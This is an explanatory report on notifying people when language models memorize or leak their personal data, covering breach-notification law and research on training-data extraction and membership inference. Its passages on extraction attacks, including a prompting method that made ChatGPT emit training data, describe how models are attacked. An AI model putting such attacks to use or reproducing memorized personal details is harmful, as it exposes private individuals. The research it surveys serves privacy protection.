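# Notifying individuals when AI models memorize or leak their personal information

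## What a memorized record is and how breach notices work

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous collections of text. Some of that text includes private people's names, phone numbers, home addresses and illnesses, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce it word for word. When a hacker steals a company's customer records, laws in every US state and across the European Union can require the company to tell the customers. It remains unsettled whether anyone should tell a person whose details a language model has memorized or revealed. Few authors have written about that question directly, so most of the evidence comes from breach-notification law, medicine, studies of what ordinary breach letters achieve, and computer science research on extracting training data from models.

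### How a passage ends up inside a model

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training repeatedly adjusts. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, and the model uses its parameters to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example "The dog barked at the", for which a trained model assigns "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

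The software produces text by repeating the same prediction. It picks a token, adds it to the text, and computes probabilities for the next one. Some systems always pick the most probable token, so the same prompt generally gives the same output. Many draw at random according to the probabilities, so one user may see a passage that another user who types the same question does not.

Most of what training leaves behind is general, such as grammar and common facts. Memorization, a model's storing of a specific passage so that it can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly, is a special case. Lemley and Cooper describe it as a probability distribution so sharply peaked that one continuation dominates all others. The arithmetic is simple. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given everything before it:

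P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token. If training left no trace of the number, the model has about a one in ten chance of getting each digit right, and it produces the full number about once in ten billion attempts. If training raised the probability of each correct digit to 95 percent, the model produces the full number in about 60 percent of attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In both cases, the model contains no table entry with a name in one column and a number in the other.

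That is why nobody can look up or delete a memorized record the way an administrator can with a row in a database. According to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build a model typically don't know precisely what information it retains or where, because the scientific questions are still open, not because companies are hiding the answers. Researchers therefore usually study memorization through extraction, which means deliberately getting a model to output memorized training data. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized a passage, because commercial chatbots use filters that can block text the parameters still encode.

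Lemley and Cooper think it is fair, in a precise technical sense, to say that the model "stores" the passage, but courts have reached different answers to a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Copyright law doesn't settle the question for personal data, but the disagreement shows how a company might truthfully deny keeping a file on someone whose details its model can output.

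Memorized text can also differ slightly from the original, for instance by a comma or a semicolon. A difference that small hardly matters in a novel, but a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else.

Repetition is one common cause of memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, links exact reproduction to passages that occur many times in the training data and to overfitting, which is training that fits particular examples too closely. Models can also memorize rare passages, which matters for private people because their details tend to appear on only a page or two. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced both kinds of memorization through the training of Pythia, a family of language models. The rest of the training data worked comparatively strongly against memorizing the frequent passages,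 and repeated exposure seemed to prevent forgetting. This opposing effect was weaker for the rare passages, which is consistent with their staying memorized after few exposures. The study also says that understanding of how and where memorization develops is still limited.

*Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief (King and Saade, 2026), reports that models are more likely to memorize data that comes late in training, and perhaps also unusual data. The last stage is often fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. Organizations often fine-tune on their own internal records, so the most sensitive data may come at the stage when the model is most likely to memorize it.

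### Four events that go by the name of leak

News reports use "AI leak" for several different things. Here it means a model leak, in which personal data from training reaches someone through a model's output. This can happen through extraction, when someone deliberately tries to obtain the data, or through regurgitation, when memorized data appears during ordinary use.

A service leak exposes chats, files or account data that an AI company holds outside the model. In October 2026, researchers at the security outlet Cybernews described one at 302.ai, a platform that resells access to several companies' models. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that 17.6 million files were in a publicly accessible storage bucket, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Some logs contained dates of birth, contact information and home addresses. Several came from a sex doll manufacturer's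 customer-support chatbot, whose users may never have heard of 302.ai. The data went offline after the researchers contacted the company, and they found no evidence that anyone malicious had taken it. The exposure was not evidence of a breach at the companies whose models 302.ai resells.

This accident was large but conventional. The data was in ordinary files, so someone could open them, search for addresses, close the storage bucket and list the people to notify. No one can do any of this with a model's parameters.

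The two kinds of leak are connected, however. King and Saade cite their own study, which found that six major US developers all used customers' chats for further training by default. A conversation that a badly configured server could expose today could later leak from a model trained on it.

A chatbot can also output personal data that it has just fetched. Many systems can search the web while composing an answer, so a phone number in the output may come from a page that is currently online. In that case, the model's parameters need not contain the number, and taking the page down may be enough to stop it from appearing. Taking the page down does not remove a number that a model has already memorized.

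Finally, the output may be a hallucination, meaning personal data that looks real but that the model made up. A model that has not memorized a phone number for a given name still assigns probabilities to digits, and the software still picks ten of them. The result has the right format and may even be a stranger's working number. King and Saade point out that a model may also output a true detail about someone by inferring it from other data, such as demographic patterns, without having memorized anything about that person. So even a correct record does not establish a model leak.

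Two invented cases help to keep the discussion concrete.

In case A, a woman posts her name and mobile number on a web forum. Years later, a developer (the organization that trains a model) scrapes the page along with much of the rest of the web and trains a general chatbot on the data. The chatbot gives her number to a stranger.

In case B, a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own clinic notes to help staff draft letters. The model outputs part of one patient's notes to an employee who isn't involved in her care. The hospital is also the deployer, the organization that offers the model to its users, and it has the patient's address on file. In case A, the developer has never dealt with the woman.

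### From discovery to letter

Notification after an ordinary breach takes four steps. The organization discovers, or hears from an outsider, that someone may have obtained data. It assesses which data is involved, whose it is, and how much harm could follow. It then reports the breach to a regulator and notifies the people affected.

Laws differ on whether the regulator or the affected individuals must be told first, and on the level of risk that triggers each notice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organization normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. The threshold for telling individuals is higher, and the organization must write to them only if the breach poses a high risk to their rights and freedoms, as the compliance company TrustArc explains. The European Commission has proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and applying the high-risk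 threshold to both notices. That proposal was still in committee in August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. In California, companies notify residents first. Since January 1, 2026, they have had 30 days from discovering a breach to do so, as Data Protection Report (2025) sets out, with extra time where police need it or where the company is still working out the scope. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the company must also send a sample of the letter to the state Attorney General within 15 days of notifying them.

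California is also where the practice began. In early April 2002 an intruder broke into the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held names, social security numbers and payroll information for all 265,000 state employees. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, reports that staff found the break-in on May 7, during routine maintenance, and that the employees heard of it on May 21. The server had been outside the center's firewall. Investigators had told the center to keep quiet while they worked, and nobody could establish whether the intruder had taken the records. The center's director told a state senate subcommittee that he doubted anyone would ever be completely sure.

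State Senator Steve Peace then reworked a pending bill to deal with the problem. The result, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), took effect on July 1, 2003. It required state agencies and anyone doing business in California to notify residents "without unreasonable delay" if an unauthorized person had acquired, or had probably acquired, their unencrypted personal information. The bill was evidently aimed at identity theft, because it covered only a name combined with a social security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, or the means of getting into a financial account. An organization that held the data for someone else had to alert the owner, who would then tell the individuals.

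The act also let an organization replace individual letters with what the statute calls substitute notice if the letters would cost more than $250,000, if more than 500,000 people were affected, or if the organization lacked contact details. Substitute notice meant e-mailing people whose e-mail addresses it had, posting a conspicuous notice on its website, and notifying major statewide media.

Unlike the modern chain, the original act included no report to a regulator and no separate test of likely harm. Its risk assessment covered only whether someone had acquired the data. The act also did not specify what the letter had to contain. A later amendment, described in EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011), set out the required contents and required notice to the Attorney General. Californian letters are now titled "Notice of Data Breach" and must use plain language.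 Lawmakers have also expanded the list of covered data, which now includes medical information.

Breach notices are designed for cases in which somebody has taken a file containing a list of names. The Teale break-in shows that even in 2002 it was not safe to assume the file had been taken. The design fits a memorized record even less well, because there is no file to inspect.

### What a notice is for

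California's lawmakers justified breach notices mainly as a way for people to protect themselves. They found that victims of identity theft must act quickly to limit the damage, and so need to be told quickly. Figures that Skinner collected from the time support this. Victims typically discovered the theft 14 months after it happened, and the average victim spent 175 hours on repairs. Credit card companies objected that their customers did not need to know, since "zero liability" policies covered any fraud. Skinner answers that many issuers still expected cardholders to spot bad transactions on their statements, which is easier for someone who knows to look. But the self-protection argument applies only when the person notified can do something useful, and while the woman in case A can change her number, at some inconvenience, the patient in case B cannot change her medical history.

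A notice can also let people use their legal rights. Senate Bill 1386 allowed customers to sue over violations that injured them, but people can't sue over a violation they haven't heard of. With AI training, people often lack the knowledge they need even before a leak. King and Saade write that the vast majority of people have no idea that developers use their personal data to train AI, which makes it difficult or impossible for them to object or opt out. A message to the woman in case A might be her first sign that the developer has her data.

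Another purpose of breach notices is to give organizations a reason to prevent breaches, since they must disclose the ones they have. Skinner saw the Californian act as part of a shift from punishing hackers toward holding the hacked organizations responsible for poor security, and the server outside the firewall helped make the case for that shift. Supporters of the 2025 reform still argued along these lines. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 446* (2025), the campaign group Oakland Privacy warns that vague deadlines let businesses delay disclosure to protect their reputations. The evidence on whether notification laws make organizations more careful comes from ordinary breaches.

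The last purpose is to respect a person's claim to know what has happened to information about them, even if they can do nothing about it. The 2025 bill's author touched on this by writing that residents should not be "left in the dark". King and Saade give an example that involves training data, though not a model leak. Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, a database of more than four million images for training facial recognition systems, partly from old photographs on Flickr. In 2019 New York Times reporters traced pictures of children in the database back to the people who had posted them, many of them the parents. None had known the pictures were being used this way. Some of the children, by then teenagers or older, were frustrated that others were using their faces without their consent or control, a complaint that did not depend on anyone having lost money.

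These purposes sometimes require different kinds of notice. In case A, a public announcement by the developer could embarrass it into better filtering even if the woman never saw the announcement, but her own claim to know would not be met unless she saw it.

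## How personal data is found in a model and what a finding proves

Nobody can look up a memorized phone number in a model's files, so finding one requires getting the model to output it and then working out where it came from. Researchers have done this many times since 2020 and found that models do memorize contact details, but that much of what looks like a leaked record is either right by chance or made up.

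### An extraction study from start to finish

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues set the pattern for later work in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on about 40 gigabytes of public web pages.

First, the model generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, some with no prompt and some from a few words of ordinary web text.

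Most of this output was not memorized, so the researchers ranked the passages by how likely they were to come from the training data. A model tends to assign a high probability to text it has memorized, but also to predictable text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers therefore looked for passages that GPT-2 rated as far more probable than a second measure would suggest. One such measure was the probability assigned by a smaller version of GPT-2. Another was how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage, since such programs shrink repetitive text a great deal and random-looking text hardly at all. A passage was a good candidate for memorized text if GPT-2 gave it a high probability but the program could barely shrink it. This kind of ranking is a form of membership inference, which means testing whether a particular record was in a model's training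 data.

The researchers then picked 1,800 candidates and searched the web for exact matches, and GPT-2's creators compared the candidates with the original training data. About one in three (604) had been memorized. With the best combination of prompting and ranking, two in three candidates were memorized.

The researchers sorted the 604 passages by content. Excluding people in the news, 46 contained the names of individuals. Another 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One passage gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, which had been online as contact information for a software project. The researchers contacted that person before publishing and received permission to use the example, so at least one person in the study was notified individually, though by academics rather than the developer.

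These totals are minimums because the researchers inspected only 1,800 of the 600,000 passages. They note that more candidates would probably have yielded more memorized text.

### From GPT-2 to current models

Chatbots, unlike GPT-2, are trained further to behave like assistants. This training can hide memorized data without removing it. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first tested the model behind ChatGPT for *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), it appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model. They then found a prompting method that made it drop its chatbot style and output training data 150 times as often as it normally did. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in query fees.

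OpenAI had not disclosed what ChatGPT was trained on, so the researchers checked its output against nine terabytes of public web text they had assembled. They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical. News articles written after the web text was collected shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with it, apart from direct quotations, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. As far as they knew, the attack worked on no other commercial model they had tried.

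That attack is now in the past, but newer models still reproduce contact details under the right conditions. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues took web passages that contained an email address or phone number, gave each model the 200 tokens immediately before it, and counted only exact matches. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, produced 329 of 4,695 email addresses (7 percent) and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers (13 percent). Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B produced 328 email addresses and 285 phone numbers.

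The researchers also translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. With translated prompts, Llama 3.2 3B still produced more than half as many email addresses as it did in English, and 14 to 29 percent as many phone numbers. A developer who tests only in the language of the original page will therefore miss some prompts that make the model reveal a record.

This test is close to a worst case because the tester already has the page that contains the record, which a stranger chatting with a bot normally doesn't. When the researchers reworded the English passages instead of quoting them, they recovered between a quarter and a third as many email addresses.

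Google's own tests look much more reassuring. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, Google's researchers sampled a large amount of training text evenly across sources. They gave the model 50 tokens and compared its next 50 with the original. They then ran the memorized outputs through a tool that detects personal information. The tool matches broadly and ignores context, so it tends to flag too much, but it flagged nothing. The report concludes that the rate of personal data is low and "below our detection thresholds", which does not mean there is none. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report gives the same result for Google's commercial models of that generation. The *Gemma 2* (2024) report found lower-severity personal information in 0.00026 percent of memorized data, and no high-severity cases.

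Both sets of results can be right, because they measure different things. Google estimated how much of a model's typical training text the model reproduces. Nazare and colleagues picked passages because they contained contact details, supplied four times as much context, and counted a success if the model reproduced just the address or number. Google's approach is more informative about a model as a whole, and theirs about people whose details are on a web page. Nazare and colleagues also tested small open models, so their percentages don't apply directly to the large commercial chatbots of 2026.

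### Memorized, guessed or made up

A string that looks like an email address is very weak evidence of a leak. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues tested this in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), using seven older open models whose training data is public and includes a large collection of emails from the energy company Enron. This let them check every output against a list of real addresses and phone numbers. In a typical run of 5,000 prompts, one model produced 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, but only 27 were on the list. It also produced 939 phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list.

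Some of the others may have been real details from elsewhere in the training data; the researchers didn't check. Even so, a company that tried to notify everyone whose "data" appeared in such a run would probably send most of its messages to addresses that don't exist or to people the model had memorized nothing about.

A correct email address can also be a guess. If a prompt contains someone's full name, the model can join the first and last names with a dot, add a common mail provider, and often be right. Luo, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) that guessing from clues in the prompt accounts for most of the leakage that earlier studies reported. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each piece of personal data already appeared in the prompt. For the email addresses that the largest model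 got right, the overlap averaged 90 percent, against 50 percent for the ones it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts with little overlap, the models recovered almost no personal data in any language.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't rule out memorization. An address built from a name can be both easy to guess and memorized, so excluding all such cases undercounts memorization. Luo and colleagues also ran a test with generic requests that named nobody. They call the leakage in that test negligible, with a hit rate of 0.28 percent for phone numbers, yet their largest model's output included 2,074 numbers that they counted as real. The rewording experiment is also evidence against guessing. A model that guesses an address from a name should do about as well when the surrounding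 sentences change but the name stays, and the models that Nazare and colleagues tested did far worse.

The field has lacked a standard way to separate memorization from guessing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the same test on similar text that the model can't have memorized, to see how often it succeeds there. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of an open model, OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the older passages. The test's false-positive rate, which the researchers set from the newer passages, was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, so almost all of the apparent memorization was real.

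That is a problem for personal data, since phone numbers and email addresses are short. But some are more predictable than others. Ten correct digits are much harder to produce by chance than ten words of an encyclopedia article, while an email address based on a person's name may be easier.

The same logic could work for a single record. In case A, where a chatbot gives a woman's mobile number to a stranger, the developer could compute the probability that the model assigns to her number after her name, and to each of 999 other numbers with the same area code. If the model had retained nothing about her number, it would have the highest probability only about one time in 1,000. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, and users of a public chatbot see only the text.

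### What makes memorization more likely

Repetition in the training data has the clearest effect. Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often each Enron address occurred in that data and how many addresses appeared at least once in the 315,000 outputs from all their runs.

| Times the address occurs in training | Addresses in this group | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
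| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The rate barely changes until an address occurs more than a dozen times, then climbs steeply. Repetition like this typically comes from email signatures, which are copied in every reply. Private people whose details are on one or two pages are much safer by this measure, but one in 600 is still thousands of people in a crawl of millions of addresses.

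The GPT-2 study found memorized random-looking strings that each came from a single document, but every example it lists occurred at least 10 times within that document. These examples are therefore not evidence that models memorize text they have seen only once, although the study is sometimes cited for that claim.

Larger models generally memorize more. In the Pythia family, whose models were trained on the same data in the same order, the number of real addresses per run rose from 6 at 160 million parameters to 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. But changes in training can outweigh the effect of size. Google found only marginal differences between the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and all of them memorized less than earlier models did.

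Longer prompts usually also help. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorized passages by prompting GPT-2 with a few words of web text. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of them when given the same few words again, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that preceded the memorized part.

In case B, a hospital fine-tunes a model on a small dataset of its own clinic notes. Training software typically goes through a small dataset several times, so the model sees the same notes repeatedly. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, in *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical sentences in each of four languages. Given the first five words of a sentence, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 different stretches of training text, and with longer prompts it reproduced more than 13,000. The English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 with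 five words, and its count eventually fell as prompts grew longer. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in the languages' structure, but they also started from a different base model for each language, which could explain part of it. They did not compare the results with sentences outside the training data, so some of the matches may be stock medical phrases. The study suggests that a hospital should test its own model in its own language before relying on figures from a general chatbot.

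### How often a memorized record comes out

Suppose that one query yields a record with probability q, and that each query is independent of the others. The chance that the record fails to appear is 1 − q for one query and (1 − q)ⁿ for n queries. So the chance that it appears at least once is

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a particular record. A tester who sends a thousand queries has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing that record at least once. The chance rises to 63 percent with a million queries and 95 percent with three million.

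This means that a popular chatbot can reveal a record to the public even though the developer's tests missed it. If users send 100,000 queries a day that could elicit the record, it has nearly a 10 percent chance of appearing on any given day and a 95 percent chance within a month. The developer and the person concerned might not notice.

The phrase "of the kind that could bring the record out" matters because a request for a soup recipe has practically no chance of producing anyone's phone number. If only questions that name the woman in case A can produce her number, and ten people a year ask about her, the chance of a leak in a given year is one in 100,000. The independence assumption also fails for systems that always pick the most probable token, where a tester learns no more from sending a prompt a thousand times than from sending it once.

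A model can memorize text that it is so unlikely to generate that no one will ever see it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author, which was not. The comparison indicated that the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel, but only 12.3 percent would come out word for word, with 95 percent probability, within 100,000 queries. If the model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of generating a passage on each attempt, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both demonstrably memorized and obtainable with a realistic number of queries. Personal data needs the same distinction,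 because a memorized phone number that the model is this unlikely to generate has no practical risk of leaking through ordinary queries.

### What has to be established before anyone is told

Suppose a tester finds what seems to be the number of the woman in case A. Before anyone tells her that a model memorized and leaked it, someone should establish that the number was in the training data, that it is really hers, and that it came from the model rather than a live web search.

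Personal data in an answer may come from a web search rather than from the model itself. The deployer can check this easily, because its logs can show whether the system ran a search before answering. An outsider can repeat the query with search switched off, if the product allows it. A search is also a less likely explanation if the source page is no longer online. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced material that had since disappeared from the linked pages.

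An output can be false even if every fragment of it comes from the training data. One of the GPT-2 outputs described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. The model had memorized each piece but combined them into a false and defamatory claim. Even when a name and number are correct, matching them to a particular living person takes further work.

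An outsider often cannot show that the number was in the training data. A developer can search its own data, as GPT-2's creators did for Carlini and colleagues, but most developers don't disclose what they trained on. Nazare and colleagues could not confirm that the passages they used were in the training data of Llama or Qwen, and inferred it from the results. Outsiders usually search for the text on the web or in a public crawl instead. This can mislead them, because a developer may have filtered out a page that is still online or trained on one that has since been deleted. A web search should find none of the clinic notes in case B.

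In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi sent 200 simple queries to VaultGemma, a Google model. In two cases, it returned personal information that they could verify on the public web. Without access to the training data, they could not tell whether the model had memorized the information, and they say the two cases are not calibrated evidence of memorization.

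Membership inference needs only the model and the record, but it is poor evidence about one person. It works tolerably well for ranking thousands of candidates that somebody will check later. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses and got average scores between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Mishra and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on medical text and got accuracies between 0.50 and 0.59. A hospital that sent letters on that basis would be wrong nearly half the time. Even a correct letter could reveal something sensitive, such as that the person had been a patient.

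How much of this proof a developer needs depends on what it plans to tell the person in the notice. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that when a model outputs a real person's contact details, those details are exposed whether the model copied them or inferred them from a pattern. On that view, the woman in case A has reason to want to know that a chatbot is giving out her number. But the developer needs to be sure that it trained on her forum post before telling her so.

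### Why a clean test doesn't prove absence

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy to avoid memorization. This method puts a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the finished model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests on roughly a million training passages detected no memorization.

Diwan and colleagues then ran nearly the same test on different passages. They took 14,460 sequences that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly. With five attempts per sequence, the figure rose to 9.8 percent. A comparable Google model trained without differential privacy reproduced 10.9 percent on the first attempt, so differential privacy helped, but less than one would expect from Google's result of zero. The two results are consistent because the mathematical guarantee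 covers one example at a time and is weaker for text that recurs in many examples, while an even sample of the training data consists mostly of text that occurs only once.

A test that finds no memorized passages can also miss many of them. If a share r of all passages is memorized, the chance of finding none in n random draws is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5 percent as long as r is below about 3/n, so a million draws that find none are compatible with about three memorized passages per million. A training set of one trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards, contains ten billion passages of 100 tokens, so that rate would mean about 30,000 memorized passages. Most would probably contain no personal data, but the test couldn't rule out that some do.

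Whether a test finds memorization also depends on how it defines a match. Google's tests count a passage as memorized only if all or nearly all of the 50 tokens match. If a model outputs the right phone number and then continues with different text, the passage would not count, even though the number's owner cares only about the number.

Prompts that nobody has tried yet might also reveal memorized data. In 2023, ChatGPT seemed to reveal almost none until researchers changed how they prompted it. Cooper and colleagues account for this in their method, so a test can support a claim of memorization but can never show that a model has not memorized something. If a developer queries its model a million times about the woman in case A and never sees her number, it can say with 95 percent confidence that such queries produce the number fewer than about three times in a million, but it can't tell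 her that the number isn't in the model.

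## Who learns of a leak and whether they can reach the person

Someone with proof of a leak can notify the affected person only if they can also find that person. After an ordinary breach, one organization usually has the affected files, the access logs and the customers' addresses. When a model leaks personal data, several organizations may each have part of the information needed for a notice, and often none of them has the person's address.

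### Who holds which part of the evidence

The developer holds the training data, so it is best able to confirm that a string came from there, as OpenAI did for Carlini and colleagues. But the developer may not see what its model outputs. If another company runs the model in its own product, that company may have the only logs. Anyone can run an open model, such as the Llama and Qwen models that Nazare and colleagues tested, on their own computer, where the developer sees none of the output.

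The deployer can read its logs, but a phone number in a log looks the same whether the model memorized it or made it up. An outside researcher who has extracted text from the model usually can't tell whether ordinary users have received it too.

Those users may not notice anything. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, describes a user who asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. A user who never dialed the number would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The entry doesn't establish where the number came from, so the incident isn't evidence of memorization. However, a memorized number would have looked the same to the user.

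KC, Neekhra and colleagues point out in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) that a security researcher, a malicious collector of personal data and an ordinary user can all cause the same incident, with different legal consequences. The researcher may report the leak, the user may overlook it, and the collector has good reason to keep quiet. The woman in case A, whose mobile number a chatbot gives to a stranger, might learn of the leak only when strangers start calling, and she might still not know where they got her number.

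### Who is legally responsible at each stage

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. The controller may be the developer, the deployer, both or someone else. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) that "developer" and "deployer" do not correspond to the legal roles. That guidance applies a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the roles are the same as in the GDPR.

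The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national privacy regulators, covers the scraping stage in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A developer that hires a firm to scrape the web on its instructions is generally the controller. If the developer uses a dataset that another organization has already scraped, each is in principle responsible for its own part. If the two organizations plan the scraping and the model together, they are jointly responsible.

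Responsibility can divide again once the model is in use. In an example from the EDPS, one EU institution builds a recruitment tool on an outside company's language model, and a second institution buys the tool and enters its own applicants' data. The first institution is the controller for developing the tool, and the second is the controller for using it. The first cannot see the second's system or data. The outside company is neither a controller nor a processor (an organization that handles data on a controller's behalf) for the tool's development.

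Now suppose this tool, while summarizing a CV, outputs a stranger's phone number that the outside company's model had memorized. The EDPS doesn't discuss such a case, but it counts reproducing memorized personal data as processing that can happen during use. The second institution would therefore be processing the stranger's data without knowing it. It has the output, the outside company has the training data, and the institution that built the tool has neither. Whether any of them would owe the stranger a notice depends on the rules for personal data breaches.

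In case A, probably none of the organizations involved has an account for the woman. The developer's only connection to her is a post she wrote on someone else's forum. The forum's operator may still have her email address, but it had no part in training the model and probably hasn't heard of the leak. Even if she uses the chatbot, the developer would have to link her account to an old forum post. In case B, where a model reveals a patient's notes inside a hospital, the hospital can probably both learn of the leak and reach the patient, because it chose the training data, runs the model and has the patient's address.

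### What researchers did about the people they found

Extraction researchers often find private people's details before anyone else does, and they have usually protected these people by hiding the details when they publish. Carlini and colleagues masked the personal data in their examples and told OpenAI about their findings. They found dozens of passages with names or contact details but describe contacting only one person, because they wanted to print that person's partly masked details, not because the model had memorized them. They also concede that masking doesn't fully protect people, since others can repeat the attack they describe and recover the same details. Nasr and colleagues also warned OpenAI before publishing their attack on ChatGPT.

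More recent ethics statements focus on avoiding further exposure. Luo and colleagues did not try to identify anyone and reported their results only in aggregate or anonymized form. This avoided a new intrusion on people's privacy, but it also meant that they could not be told anything. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) addresses companies that train models, and releases its patterns for detecting personal information in the hope that developers will clean their training data.

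Another common justification is that the data was already public. The ethics statement in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites open models and a public dataset, the Pile, and denies using any private or sensitive user data. But the Pile was collected automatically, and according to Nazare and colleagues it contains a substantial amount of personal data from blogs, forums and news pages.

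Carlini and colleagues argue that public data can still raise privacy problems. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. The person they contacted had put a phone number and address online for users of a software project. A chatbot that gives these details to someone with an unrelated question takes them out of that setting. On this view, the people in these datasets have a claim to be told even though the information was already public. This doesn't settle who should tell them. Researchers are poorly placed to do it because they often can't confirm that a record is genuine and would have to investigate strangers to find their addresses.

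### Reporting channels that stop at the company

A researcher who doesn't contact the person can still tell the company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found them badly fragmented. Their forms ranged from 7 fields, on one from OpenAI, to 53, on the one from MITRE, an American research organization. Only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Recipients generally don't pass reports on, so a researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to notify each separately.

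Their own form lets a reporter send a single report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. After a model leak, a reporter could use it to specify the model version, explain how to reproduce the output, and give a session identifier that the company can use to find the conversation in its logs. This would help combine the researcher's evidence with the deployer's.

The form does much less to connect either of them with the person whose data leaked. Reporters can tag "impacted stakeholders" and say who they are as part of describing the harm, but this doesn't add those people to the recipients. In the paper's sample report, the tags are "developers" and "organizations". The system also scans free-text answers for personal data, which is sensible because a report may go to many recipients, but a company would need that data to notify someone. Longpre and colleagues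 consulted 49 experts from AI companies, universities, security bodies and other organizations, and their list of experts has no separate group for people harmed by AI systems.

Earlier proposals had a similar focus. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that shares authors with FLARE-AI and supplies its broad definition of a flaw, calls for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws to developers. Longpre and colleagues also describe a 2025 proposal by Dai and colleagues to gather reports from individuals about problems they encounter while using AI systems. This could catch a leak that a user recognizes, but the woman in case A may never have used the chatbot that gives out her number.

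### Matching a string to a person

If a company decides to tell people, it has to work out who they are. A leaked phone number or email address may offer a way to reach them, but phone companies reassign numbers to other people, and old email accounts close. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted one model 5,000 times with only a blank email header, it produced, on average, 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. These addresses are genuine, but Enron went bankrupt in 2001, so a message to an old company account would probably reach nobody.

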